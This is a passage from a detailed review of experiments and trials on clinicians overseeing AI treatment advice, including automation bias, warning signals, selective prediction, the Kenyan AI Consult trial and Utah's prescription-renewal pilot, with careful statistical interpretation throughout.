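| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | |

Physicians did better with a recommended treatment than with options to avoid (adjusted odds ratio 2.08, 95% interval 1.39 to 3.12), the only statistically significant difference between the observed rates. The 9-point lead over unaided physicians was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). It was weaker still in the preregistered analysis, which used the full ratings from 1 to 7 (odds ratio 1.22, interval 0.89 to 1.67). The experiment therefore does not establish that the model helped anyone, but it does show that physicians did far better than the poor advice they received.

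Physicians managed this partly by adjusting the recommended treatment. The researchers arranged treatments on a grid of fluids and vasopressors, and called a plan adjacent if it matched the recommendation on one and was one step away on the other. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of physicians who saw it chose an adjacent plan, compared with 25.5% of those who did not. When it was good, the figures were 21.3% and 48.7%. The first difference could be due to chance, but the effect of seeing the recommendation differed significantly between poor and good recommendations. Physicians typically kept the recommended fluids and changed the vasopressor.

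One case was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, a blood pressure of 71/53 and crackles in her lungs, which suggested that more fluid might make her breathing worse. The share of physicians who made the vasopressor depend on her response to fluid rose by 24 percentage points when the screen showed a recommended treatment. The model could not have recommended this plan, because it did not consider conditional treatments.

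Sivaraman and colleagues think a surprising recommendation made physicians reassess the patient. Some comments support this, including one from a physician who spent longer on the case because they felt watched. But only seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder, and five of them were in the group given a single recommendation.

Another explanation is that physicians simply moved part of the way towards the advice, as they did on the simulated ward. That would have helped in these cases, because when the recommendation was poor, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. If the best plan had been on the opposite side of the grid, the same habit would have led physicians away from it. With only six cases, the good result may depend on where the best plans happened to be. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the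 data.

Physicians also did not reliably reject bad advice. Recommending a treatment raised the share who chose exactly that plan from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the rise was not significantly smaller when the plan was poor. Listing options to consider had a similar effect. When the third group saw a warning against a good plan, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. A wrong warning can therefore steer doctors away from the right treatment, even though a list of treatments to avoid may look like a cautious use of AI.

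### Why doctors caught more here

Doctors look much better in these dosing experiments than in those with planted errors in language-model advice or false patient labels, partly because the experiments measured different things. Festor's 83% is the share of dangerous doses that doctors said they would stop, which doesn't show whether they would then choose a good dose. The other experiments scored diagnoses, drug choices or patients treated.

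The errors also differed. An intensive care doctor can see within seconds that an extreme dose conflicts with what she knows. A plausible but wrong diagnosis or drug does not stand out in this way, and neither did the false patient labels. Vinas and colleagues mention two other differences that could matter. Their physicians saw the AI's label before making any decision and were not told whether the system was experimental, whereas the physicians on the simulated ward had already committed to a dose and knew that the tool was unproven. Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

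Many real dosing errors are not extreme. In the earlier example of the 71-year-old man, the weight error made the screen show 17.6 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute instead of 8. For a man of 80 kilograms, that is 0.22 micrograms per kilogram per minute, more than double the intended dose but well within the range doctors use for septic shock. A doctor looking for absurd numbers would probably accept it unless she had already calculated the dose herself.

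## Experiments on making review work better

Researchers have tried several ways to make wrong AI advice easier to catch. They have warned reviewers about doubtful advice or hidden it. They have also asked reviewers for their own answers before showing them the AI's, shown them the AI's reasoning or sources, or let them review the AI's plan after the patient had left. The decisions clinicians had to make differed across the main experiments.

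| Remedy | What clinicians decided | Where the wrong advice came from |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured warnings | Diagnosis and next steps | Researchers planted it |
| Withholding doubtful predictions | Diagnosis and drug treatment | The model's own mistakes |
| AI opinion before or after the clinician's | Diagnosis and next steps | The model's own mistakes |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Diagnosis only | The model's own mistakes |
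| Cited sources | Exam-style questions, some on treatment | The model's own mistakes |
| Later sign-off | Diagnosis and care plan | The model's own mistakes |

### Warning signals

After its first planted-error trial, Qazi's team tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 physicians, all trained to use AI, worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a percentage and a traffic light for each case.

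Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating set the color of the light. According to the trial's registry entry, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 95, 90 and 40 average 75, so the light is red. Ratings of 95, 95 and 55 average about 82, so the light is orange, but it would also be orange if all three models had given 99. An orange light can therefore mean that all three models were nearly certain or that one gave a low rating. The percentage helps, but an average of 82 doesn't show that the models disagreed.

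Physicians who saw the warnings scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings made no difference when the advice was sound, the gain on the flawed cases was about 15 points. If the warnings also led physicians to reject some sound advice, scores fell on the cases with sound advice and the gain on the flawed cases was even larger. The physicians saw both cues together, so either could have produced the benefit.

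This remedy may also work better on planted errors than on natural ones. Researchers took a capable model's advice and made it wrong, and other capable models have a good chance of noticing the error. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one, and one of the three raters is from the same model family as the adviser. The light could then be orange or green beside a wrong answer. Before relying on the light, a hospital would need to know how often it turns red for natural errors and how often for good advice, because a false red light takes up the physician's time and sometimes leads them to reject a correct recommendation.

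### Withholding uncertain advice

Under selective prediction, the software hides predictions that are likely to mislead and leaves the clinician to decide alone. Developers often estimate the benefit by simulation, using the decision a clinician made without AI for each case where the prediction is hidden. This assumes that clinicians who know a prediction has been withheld decide as they would if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption on treatment decisions in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2026).

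In one experiment, 259 clinicians in nine US states treated written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real patients. Acute respiratory failure has three common causes, each with a standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of the three. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw the model's prediction for every condition. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of doubtful predictions, and had to confirm beforehand that the message did not suggest the condition was either present or absent.

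The results below cover only the conditions for which the filter flagged the prediction. About 89% of the flagged predictions were wrong.

| | No AI | Flagged predictions shown | Flagged predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. When the model wrongly predicted that a patient with pneumonia was unlikely to have it, clinicians missed needed treatment about as often whether they saw the prediction or not. This suggests that they took the lack of a prediction as reassurance.

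Suppose the AI rates heart failure as likely but defers to the doctor on pneumonia, showing no prediction for it. The doctor has one good explanation for the patient's breathlessness, and the blank beside pneumonia does not prompt her to look for another. Overlooking pneumonia in this way is close to an omission error. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take a missing prediction to mean that the condition is absent, and that conditions with a visible prediction come to mind more easily.

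Reassurance may not be the whole explanation. If clinicians only took silence to mean that the patient was fine, they should also have given fewer unnecessary treatments than they did without AI. The rates were similar (41% with AI and 40% without), though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a drop. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also have added to the later errors. It would not explain the difference between the two AI groups, because they were randomly assigned.

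Experience with decision-support software may help. When the AI withheld its prediction, the rate of missed treatment was 13 points higher than without AI among the 181 clinicians who had never used such software in practice, and 2 points higher among the 78 who had. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference formally.

The researchers built the filter in this experiment from the known diagnoses, so it hid every wrong prediction and few correct ones. A hospital's filter would have to rely on something like the model's own uncertainty, so it would let confident mistakes through and hide more correct predictions. Jabbour and colleagues also point out that missing a treatment can do more harm to these patients than giving an unnecessary one. A plainer message, such as "pneumonia not assessed", might reduce the problem,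 but they did not test one.

### Who answers first

The intensive care doctors who stopped most of the extreme doses had chosen their own doses before seeing the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. In one group, 27 US physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. In the other, 43 physicians answered using ordinary references, then gave the AI the case and their answer, and could revise. The AI could also describe where its opinion and the physician's agreed and differed.

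| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI's opinion | 75% | Not reported |
| AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | Not reported |

Chance could explain the 3-point difference between the two orders. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). They also seemed slightly faster, by 57 seconds, or by 92 seconds when the researchers left out physicians who had not followed the instructions.

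This does not make it safer for the AI to go first. The AI alone outscored the unaided physicians, so following it more closely would tend to raise their scores, while following a less accurate model would lower them. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial gives little information about how well physicians resist bad advice in either order.

When the physician goes first, she also leaves a record of what she would have done without the AI. In the study by Everett and colleagues, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician read the AI's opinion, and fell in 12. A hospital that shows the AI's answer first can't count these changes. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the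 time. They had access to the list when they chose, so their agreement is poor evidence that the list was accurate.

Without a comparison group of unaided doctors, researchers can also easily blame the AI for mistakes that doctors would have made anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors saw the AI's suggestions while they talked to the patient. When the suggestion was wrong, they made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). But doctors who never saw the suggestions made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference of about 17 points could be due to chance.

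*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* had clinicians diagnose ear images before seeing the AI's opinion. They accepted that opinion in 395 of 499 disagreements, which weakens the objection that doctors who see the AI second may cling to their first answer and ignore good advice. Their final diagnosis was right in 96% of the cases where they accepted the AI's opinion and 32% of those where they rejected it. Across all 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones.

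The physician's answer can also influence the AI, as it did in the earlier tests with misleading diagnoses. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see whether the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had. This happened even though the model was told to ignore the physician's view, which is another reason for physicians to write down their answers without showing them to the AI.

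### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check besides the conclusion. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases from scans and short histories. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists with the step-by-step argument were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those with the brief answer.

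Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find the AI's errors, but their figures for wrong advice barely support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with a step-by-step explanation and 30.6% with a brief one. The difference was clearest when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, at 94.0% with a step-by-step explanation and 81.2% with a brief one. Radiologists therefore seem to have found the longer explanation more persuasive even when it was faulty.

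The step-by-step advice was also correct slightly more often, in 16 of the 20 cases compared with 15 for the brief answers. That one extra case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. That advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases in which every format was equally right or wrong, but this also removed cases where AI support might have made the most difference.

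The list of five diagnoses did worse. Radiologists followed it 80% of the time when its top diagnosis and explanation were both wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. The formats were not all wrong on the same cases, so harder cases may explain some of the gap. The two longer formats were also about 200 words each, compared with 63 for the brief answer.

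*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2023 *JAMA* study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. A written argument is easier to compare with the patient's record than a marked-up image. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians rejected a model's reasoning in 50 cases because it was circular or contained invented facts, and 49 of the resulting answers did not get the physicians' top ranking. Physicians therefore do reject reasoning they can see is bad, but the same experiments still found them trusting wrong answers and distrusting right ones.

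Citing sources gives the reviewer something outside the model to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions, saw the AI's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows the decisions in which only the physician or only the AI was right at the start.

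| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who checked the sources nearly always kept their own answer when the sources did not support a wrong AI answer. But when a source seemed to support a wrong AI answer, most gave up a correct answer of their own. Physicians were usually right to trust the sources. The AI was correct on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support, and on 66% of the others. When the AI's answer was supported, following it corrected 93 mistakes and caused 15.

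The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The physicians also rated the sources themselves, and someone inclined to accept an answer may judge its source more generously. The questions covered treatment as well as diagnosis, but the physicians chose answers from a list, which is easier than writing a plan. Adding an explanation to a recommendation brought no clear improvement in the earlier experiments on antidepressants and on fluids, vasopressors and insulin.

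### Signing off later

A doctor reviewing AI advice during a busy clinic has little time for any of these checks. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) moved the review to a later time. Their system, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE, interviews the patient by text without giving individual medical advice. It then drafts a message to the patient and a clinical note with a diagnosis and plan. A physician reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

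The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Review took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study, but reviewers said the work took considerable effort. The AI's notes were longer than clinicians' notes and took slightly longer to review. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. In a short appointment, that would use up much of the time saved.

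The AI's drafts gave the right leading diagnosis in 81.7% of scenarios. Under the same rules, nurse practitioners and physician assistants were right in 63.3%, and early-career physicians in 53.3%. Vedadi and colleagues caution that these rules were unfamiliar to the clinicians and probably made them look worse than they are. The AI's care plans were weaker than its diagnoses, covering only 38.5% of the steps the scenarios called for, though this was still slightly more than the clinicians' plans covered.

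Independent physician raters judged that the physician reviewers' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits to the plans tended to improve follow-up arrangements and worsen the choice of tests. The raters also thought that 43.3% of the patient messages had not been edited appropriately. Some useful edits didn't affect these scores. For example, reviewers consistently removed invented statements and often added advice to seek more urgent care. The reviewers had no special training for the task, and they and the raters may have had different ideas of what the note was for.

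Later review also depends on what the AI asked the patient. The AI covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms listed for each scenario, more than either group of clinicians. But a symptom that the AI doesn't ask about and the patient doesn't mention won't appear in the transcript or the note.

Reviewers may be able to improve an AI's plan more than its diagnosis. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients talk to the AI, AMIE, before visiting a Boston clinic. Raters who did not know who wrote each plan judged the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's, with no significant difference in safety. But the clinicians never saw AMIE's plans, so the study does not show whether they would have corrected those plans. A physician also watched every conversation live, which protects patients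 but does not save physicians time.

Some clinics already have physicians sign off on treatment plans after AI drafts them. In *AI-driven personalised management platform enhances glycaemic control and remission rates*, physicians had to approve AI-drafted diabetes plans before patients received them, and could do so with a single click. The researchers did not track how often physicians accepted or rejected the drafts, so it is unclear from their results how much the approval step contributed.

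## Trials with real patients

Experts can judge whether a treatment plan looks right, but researchers have to follow patients to find out whether they recover. One of the first randomised trials to test a language model's advice this way took place in Kenya in 2025.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics that the private company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. The researchers randomly gave 52 officers access to the tool, while 51 used the same record system without it. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who learned something from the AI with one patient could apply it to the next.

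AI Consult sent the officer's notes to GPT-4o in the background. It showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one. Officers could accept, change or ignore its advice.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, most of them young or middle-aged adults and children with infections or fever. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two physicians, also unaware of the patient's group, reviewed each reported event.

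Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the AI, but the interval includes 1, so chance could explain the result.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The odds of failure are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly worse for the AI. The paper does not explain the reversal, but one can occur when patients are spread unevenly across clinics. Suppose a trial has two clinics, and clinic A sees sicker patients.

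| | Failures with the AI | Failures without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) |
| Both | 68 of 3,000 (2.3%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) |

Patients do better with the AI in both clinics, but the AI group has a higher overall failure rate because two-thirds of its patients came from clinic A, where failures are more common. Comparing patients within each clinic and then combining the results gives an odds ratio for failure of about 0.75.

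The Kenyan groups were uneven in this way. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison was biased against the AI. Differences between officers could have had a similar effect, because a few busy officers with many failures would raise their group's raw rate more than its adjusted rate.

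The researchers used this kind of adjustment throughout, and the adjusted figure is the better estimate. It corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, which could affect the result because each group had only about 100 failures.

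News reports each gave only one of the two results. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw failure rates, which are higher with the AI.

### Better notes, similar prescriptions

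The physicians on the trial's expert panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Notes from the AI group were more likely to get higher ratings for diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), completeness (1.68) and treatment plan (1.71), and each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care.

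The checks on particular conditions showed little change in what officers prescribed:

| | With the AI | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever who received antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
| Patients with a fever whose antibiotic treatment was correct, including correctly having none | 42% | 46% |
| Antimalarial prescriptions without a positive test | 20% | 24% |
| Patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure who started treatment | 17% | 24% |

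None of these differences was statistically significant. The groups were small, with 315 patients in the fever comparison and 59 antimalarial prescriptions, so the trial could have missed a moderate change in either direction. Antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient with the AI, more than the $0.04 per patient spent on using GPT-4o. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, and the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

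An earlier study at Penda also found that AI improved care, as judged from the notes, without clearly improving patients' outcomes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had AI Consult and others did not. Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. But 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others later said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

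The AI group had 7.2 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits, or one fewer for every 13.9 visits. If that was a 13% reduction, reviewers found treatment errors in about 55% of visits where clinicians didn't have the AI (7.2 ÷ 0.13). Only about one patient in 25 failed to improve, so many of the errors must have made little difference to how patients felt soon afterwards. Some concerned missing advice or follow-up plans, and many common infections clear up whatever the clinician does.

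Two other differences could have made the tool look weaker in the trial. During the earlier study, Penda actively encouraged clinicians to use the tool, and its effect grew after the encouragement began. The trial added no incentives. Many officers in the trial's control group had probably learned from an older version of the tool, which clinicians at the same 16 clinics used in 47% of consultations in mid-2024.

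### What officers did with serious alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified.

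These figures suggest that officers relied far too little on the alerts. Even if all 195 alerts they followed fully were safe, they did not fully follow the other 723 of the 918 safe alerts (79%). By comparison, the intensive care doctors in the simulated ward stopped 29% of safe doses.

The 71.6% is harder to interpret because Agweyu and colleagues give no criteria for "justified". Officers ignored the advice in 232 cases and followed it fully in 195, so at least 289 of the 716 unjustified decisions (716 − 232 − 195) came from officers who followed part of it. The panel may have objected to the parts they left out. If so, the decision of an officer who stopped a dangerous drug but skipped a recommended blood test could count as unjustified.

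Officers may also have had reasons they didn't write down, such as a patient being unable to afford a test. The review covered only red alerts, so it does not show how often the tool gave a green light to a dangerous plan.

Timing may explain some of the reluctance. While developing the tool, Penda found that advice often arrived after clinicians had explained the plan to the patient, and that they were uncomfortable retracting that plan. Penda therefore made the tool check each part of the record as soon as the clinician moved on from it. Alert fatigue may also have contributed.

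In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), many of the same researchers had physicians assess 1,469 consultations in a review of the older version. The paper reports that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations (67 of 115) but only 22% of the helpful ones. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that clinicians preferred bad advice. The 58% is the share of harmful recommendations that appeared in the final notes, while the 22% appears to be the share of risky initial plans that became safer.

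The researchers also audited the recommendations that raised major safety concerns and found that in most of them the AI had left something out or failed to flag an error, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually meant changing the plan. Clinicians made no changes in 62% of consultations, so a general reluctance to revise plans could explain much of the gap.

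### A second examination of the same patient

An expert who reads only the notes cannot know what the clinician failed to notice. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, avoided this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, by having a physician independently examine and treat every patient. A community health worker saw the patient first and wrote a plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. The physician later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Because all patients got the physician's treatment, the study can compare the quality of the plans but not their effects on recovery.

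The 21 health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients after getting the AI's feedback, and after 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. But in an analysis of 450 patients, the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans that lacked a needed drug fell from 38% to 36%, but the number of tests unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

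Three academic physicians then reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients, chosen mainly because the on-site physicians had seen serious problems or large changes in the plans. The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones. For the same patients, the on-site physicians had found errors in 93% and 90%, a drop that could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics expected more benefit from the extra care the AI recommended. The academics had more training and may have been right about the long-term risks, but the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep up the treatment.

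Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia provided an objective check. After the AI's feedback, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that case, the AI had advised making sure the test was positive before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. They also added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and only one of each was positive. The feedback did not significantly change how often health workers planned the wrong treatment for these conditions.

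The tests also showed the limits of using physicians as the standard. About 11% of the patients in the anaemia analysis had symptoms and an abnormal result, and the physicians' own plans would have missed roughly nine in ten of them.

Abaluck and colleagues also examined whether health workers separated good advice from bad. They used GPT-5 to sort the AI's recommendations by whether each would bring the plan closer to the physician's or move it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the first group and 34% of the second, so they seem to have filtered out very little bad advice. But the totals combine different types of recommendation, which matters here just as it did with the two imaginary clinics. Dividing the paper's average counts gives these rates:

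| Type of recommendation | Followed if it brought the plan closer to the physician's | Followed if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All types | 37% | 34% |

Health workers were moderately good at judging recommendations about prescriptions and advice for patients, and poor at judging those about tests. This does not show in the overall figures because many of the good recommendations concerned the patient's history or examination, and health workers seldom acted on those. Even for prescriptions, they accepted about a third of the changes that moved them away from the physician's plan, although they had been trained to expect flawed feedback and adopt only what they agreed with.

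Better information about the patient would solve only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the AI the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, its test recommendations improved somewhat, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

### Kidney alerts and deaths in some hospitals

Randomised trials have also tested alerts that warn clinicians without recommending a treatment. The early-warning system that uses nurses' notes was associated with fewer deaths in its trial, but results for kidney alerts have been less encouraging. These alerts detect acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, after it has begun rather than predicting it. They do so from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Like a sepsis flag, they can help only if the clinician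 responds well.

A trial published in 2021 randomised 6,030 US patients to an alert or usual care. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, the alerts led to higher death rates in non-teaching hospitals. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* notes that results varied widely among the trial's six hospitals. With so few hospitals, chance or local differences in care could partly explain this pattern.

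Two later randomised trials gave clinicians advice along with the alert. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, studied 5,060 US patients, and a Chinese trial published in 2024 included 2,208. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined both trials with the 2021 trial and ten other studies, and estimated 161 deaths per 1,000 patients with alerts and 167 without. Chance could explain this difference (relative risk 0.96, interval 0.89 to 1.03).

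The alerts led clinicians to consult kidney specialists more often and give fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys. More patients also had dialysis, at 68 per 1,000 with alerts compared with 59 without. The evidence is too weak to tell whether the alerts led to unnecessary treatment or made patients who needed dialysis more likely to get it. Kidney injury was less likely to get worse when the alert came with advice on what to do, which suggests that a warning alone is of limited use.

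Seven of the ten non-randomised studies of these alerts in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reported better outcomes for patients. The randomised trials suggested less benefit and possible harm in some settings.

### How large a trial has to be

The Kenyan researchers designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The control group's failure rate was 2.0%, as they had assumed, although they partly attribute the unclear result to fewer failures than expected. The bigger problem was that they designed the trial around such a large effect.

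If p is the failure rate without the AI and q is the rate with it, a standard approximation is:

patients per group = 1.5 × 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Using 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 1.5 comes from the Kenyan trial. It allows for patients of the same officer tending to have similar results, which means each extra patient adds less information. The table doubles the result to cover two groups and allows for 10% of patients dropping out.

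| Rate without the AI | Rate with the AI | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | About 7,700 |
| 2% | 1.5% | About 36,000 |
| 2% | 1.8% | About 240,000 |
| 0.4% | 0.3% | About 180,000 |

The trial's target was 9,000, slightly above the first row. The second row is close to the effect the trial estimated, so a trial four times as large would have had a good chance of confirming it. The last row is close to the trial's rates of hospital admission or death. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

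Even a large improvement in decisions can produce an effect as small as the one in the third row. In the earlier Penda study, the AI prevented treatment errors in 7.2% of visits. If avoiding such an error lowers a patient's chance of treatment failure by 3 percentage points, the overall failure rate falls by 7.2% × 3%, or about 0.2 percentage points, from 2% to 1.8%. A 14-day trial also cannot measure later benefits, such as a stroke that blood pressure treatment prevents ten years later.

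AI Consult may greatly benefit a few patients. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult recommended checking his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect. She said she would otherwise have missed the defect. One such case among thousands of visits has almost no effect on a trial's failure rate.

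Rare harms are just as hard to detect. In the trial's abstract, the researchers call the AI "safe" because reviewers did not link any serious adverse event to it, but they add that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. When none of n patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For the 4,693 patients in the AI group, that is about one in 1,600. If the AI seriously harmed patients at that rate, it would harm four or five a week at Penda's clinics, which see more than 1,000 patients a day.

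## Pilots that remove the clinician from routine decisions

Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial decided for themselves what to do with AI Consult's advice. Utah is testing software, run by the company Doctronic, that renews prescriptions a clinician has already written and may eventually do so without a clinician's approval. The state announced the pilot in January 2026. In October a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the results so far show how often doctors agree with the software, not what happens to patients when no doctor checks.

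### From request to pharmacy

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Its contract with Doctronic, signed in October 2025, is public as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

Under the agreement, a patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph, then checks Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise, the patient answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it works, and any side effects, new illnesses or allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the software recommends another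 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose.

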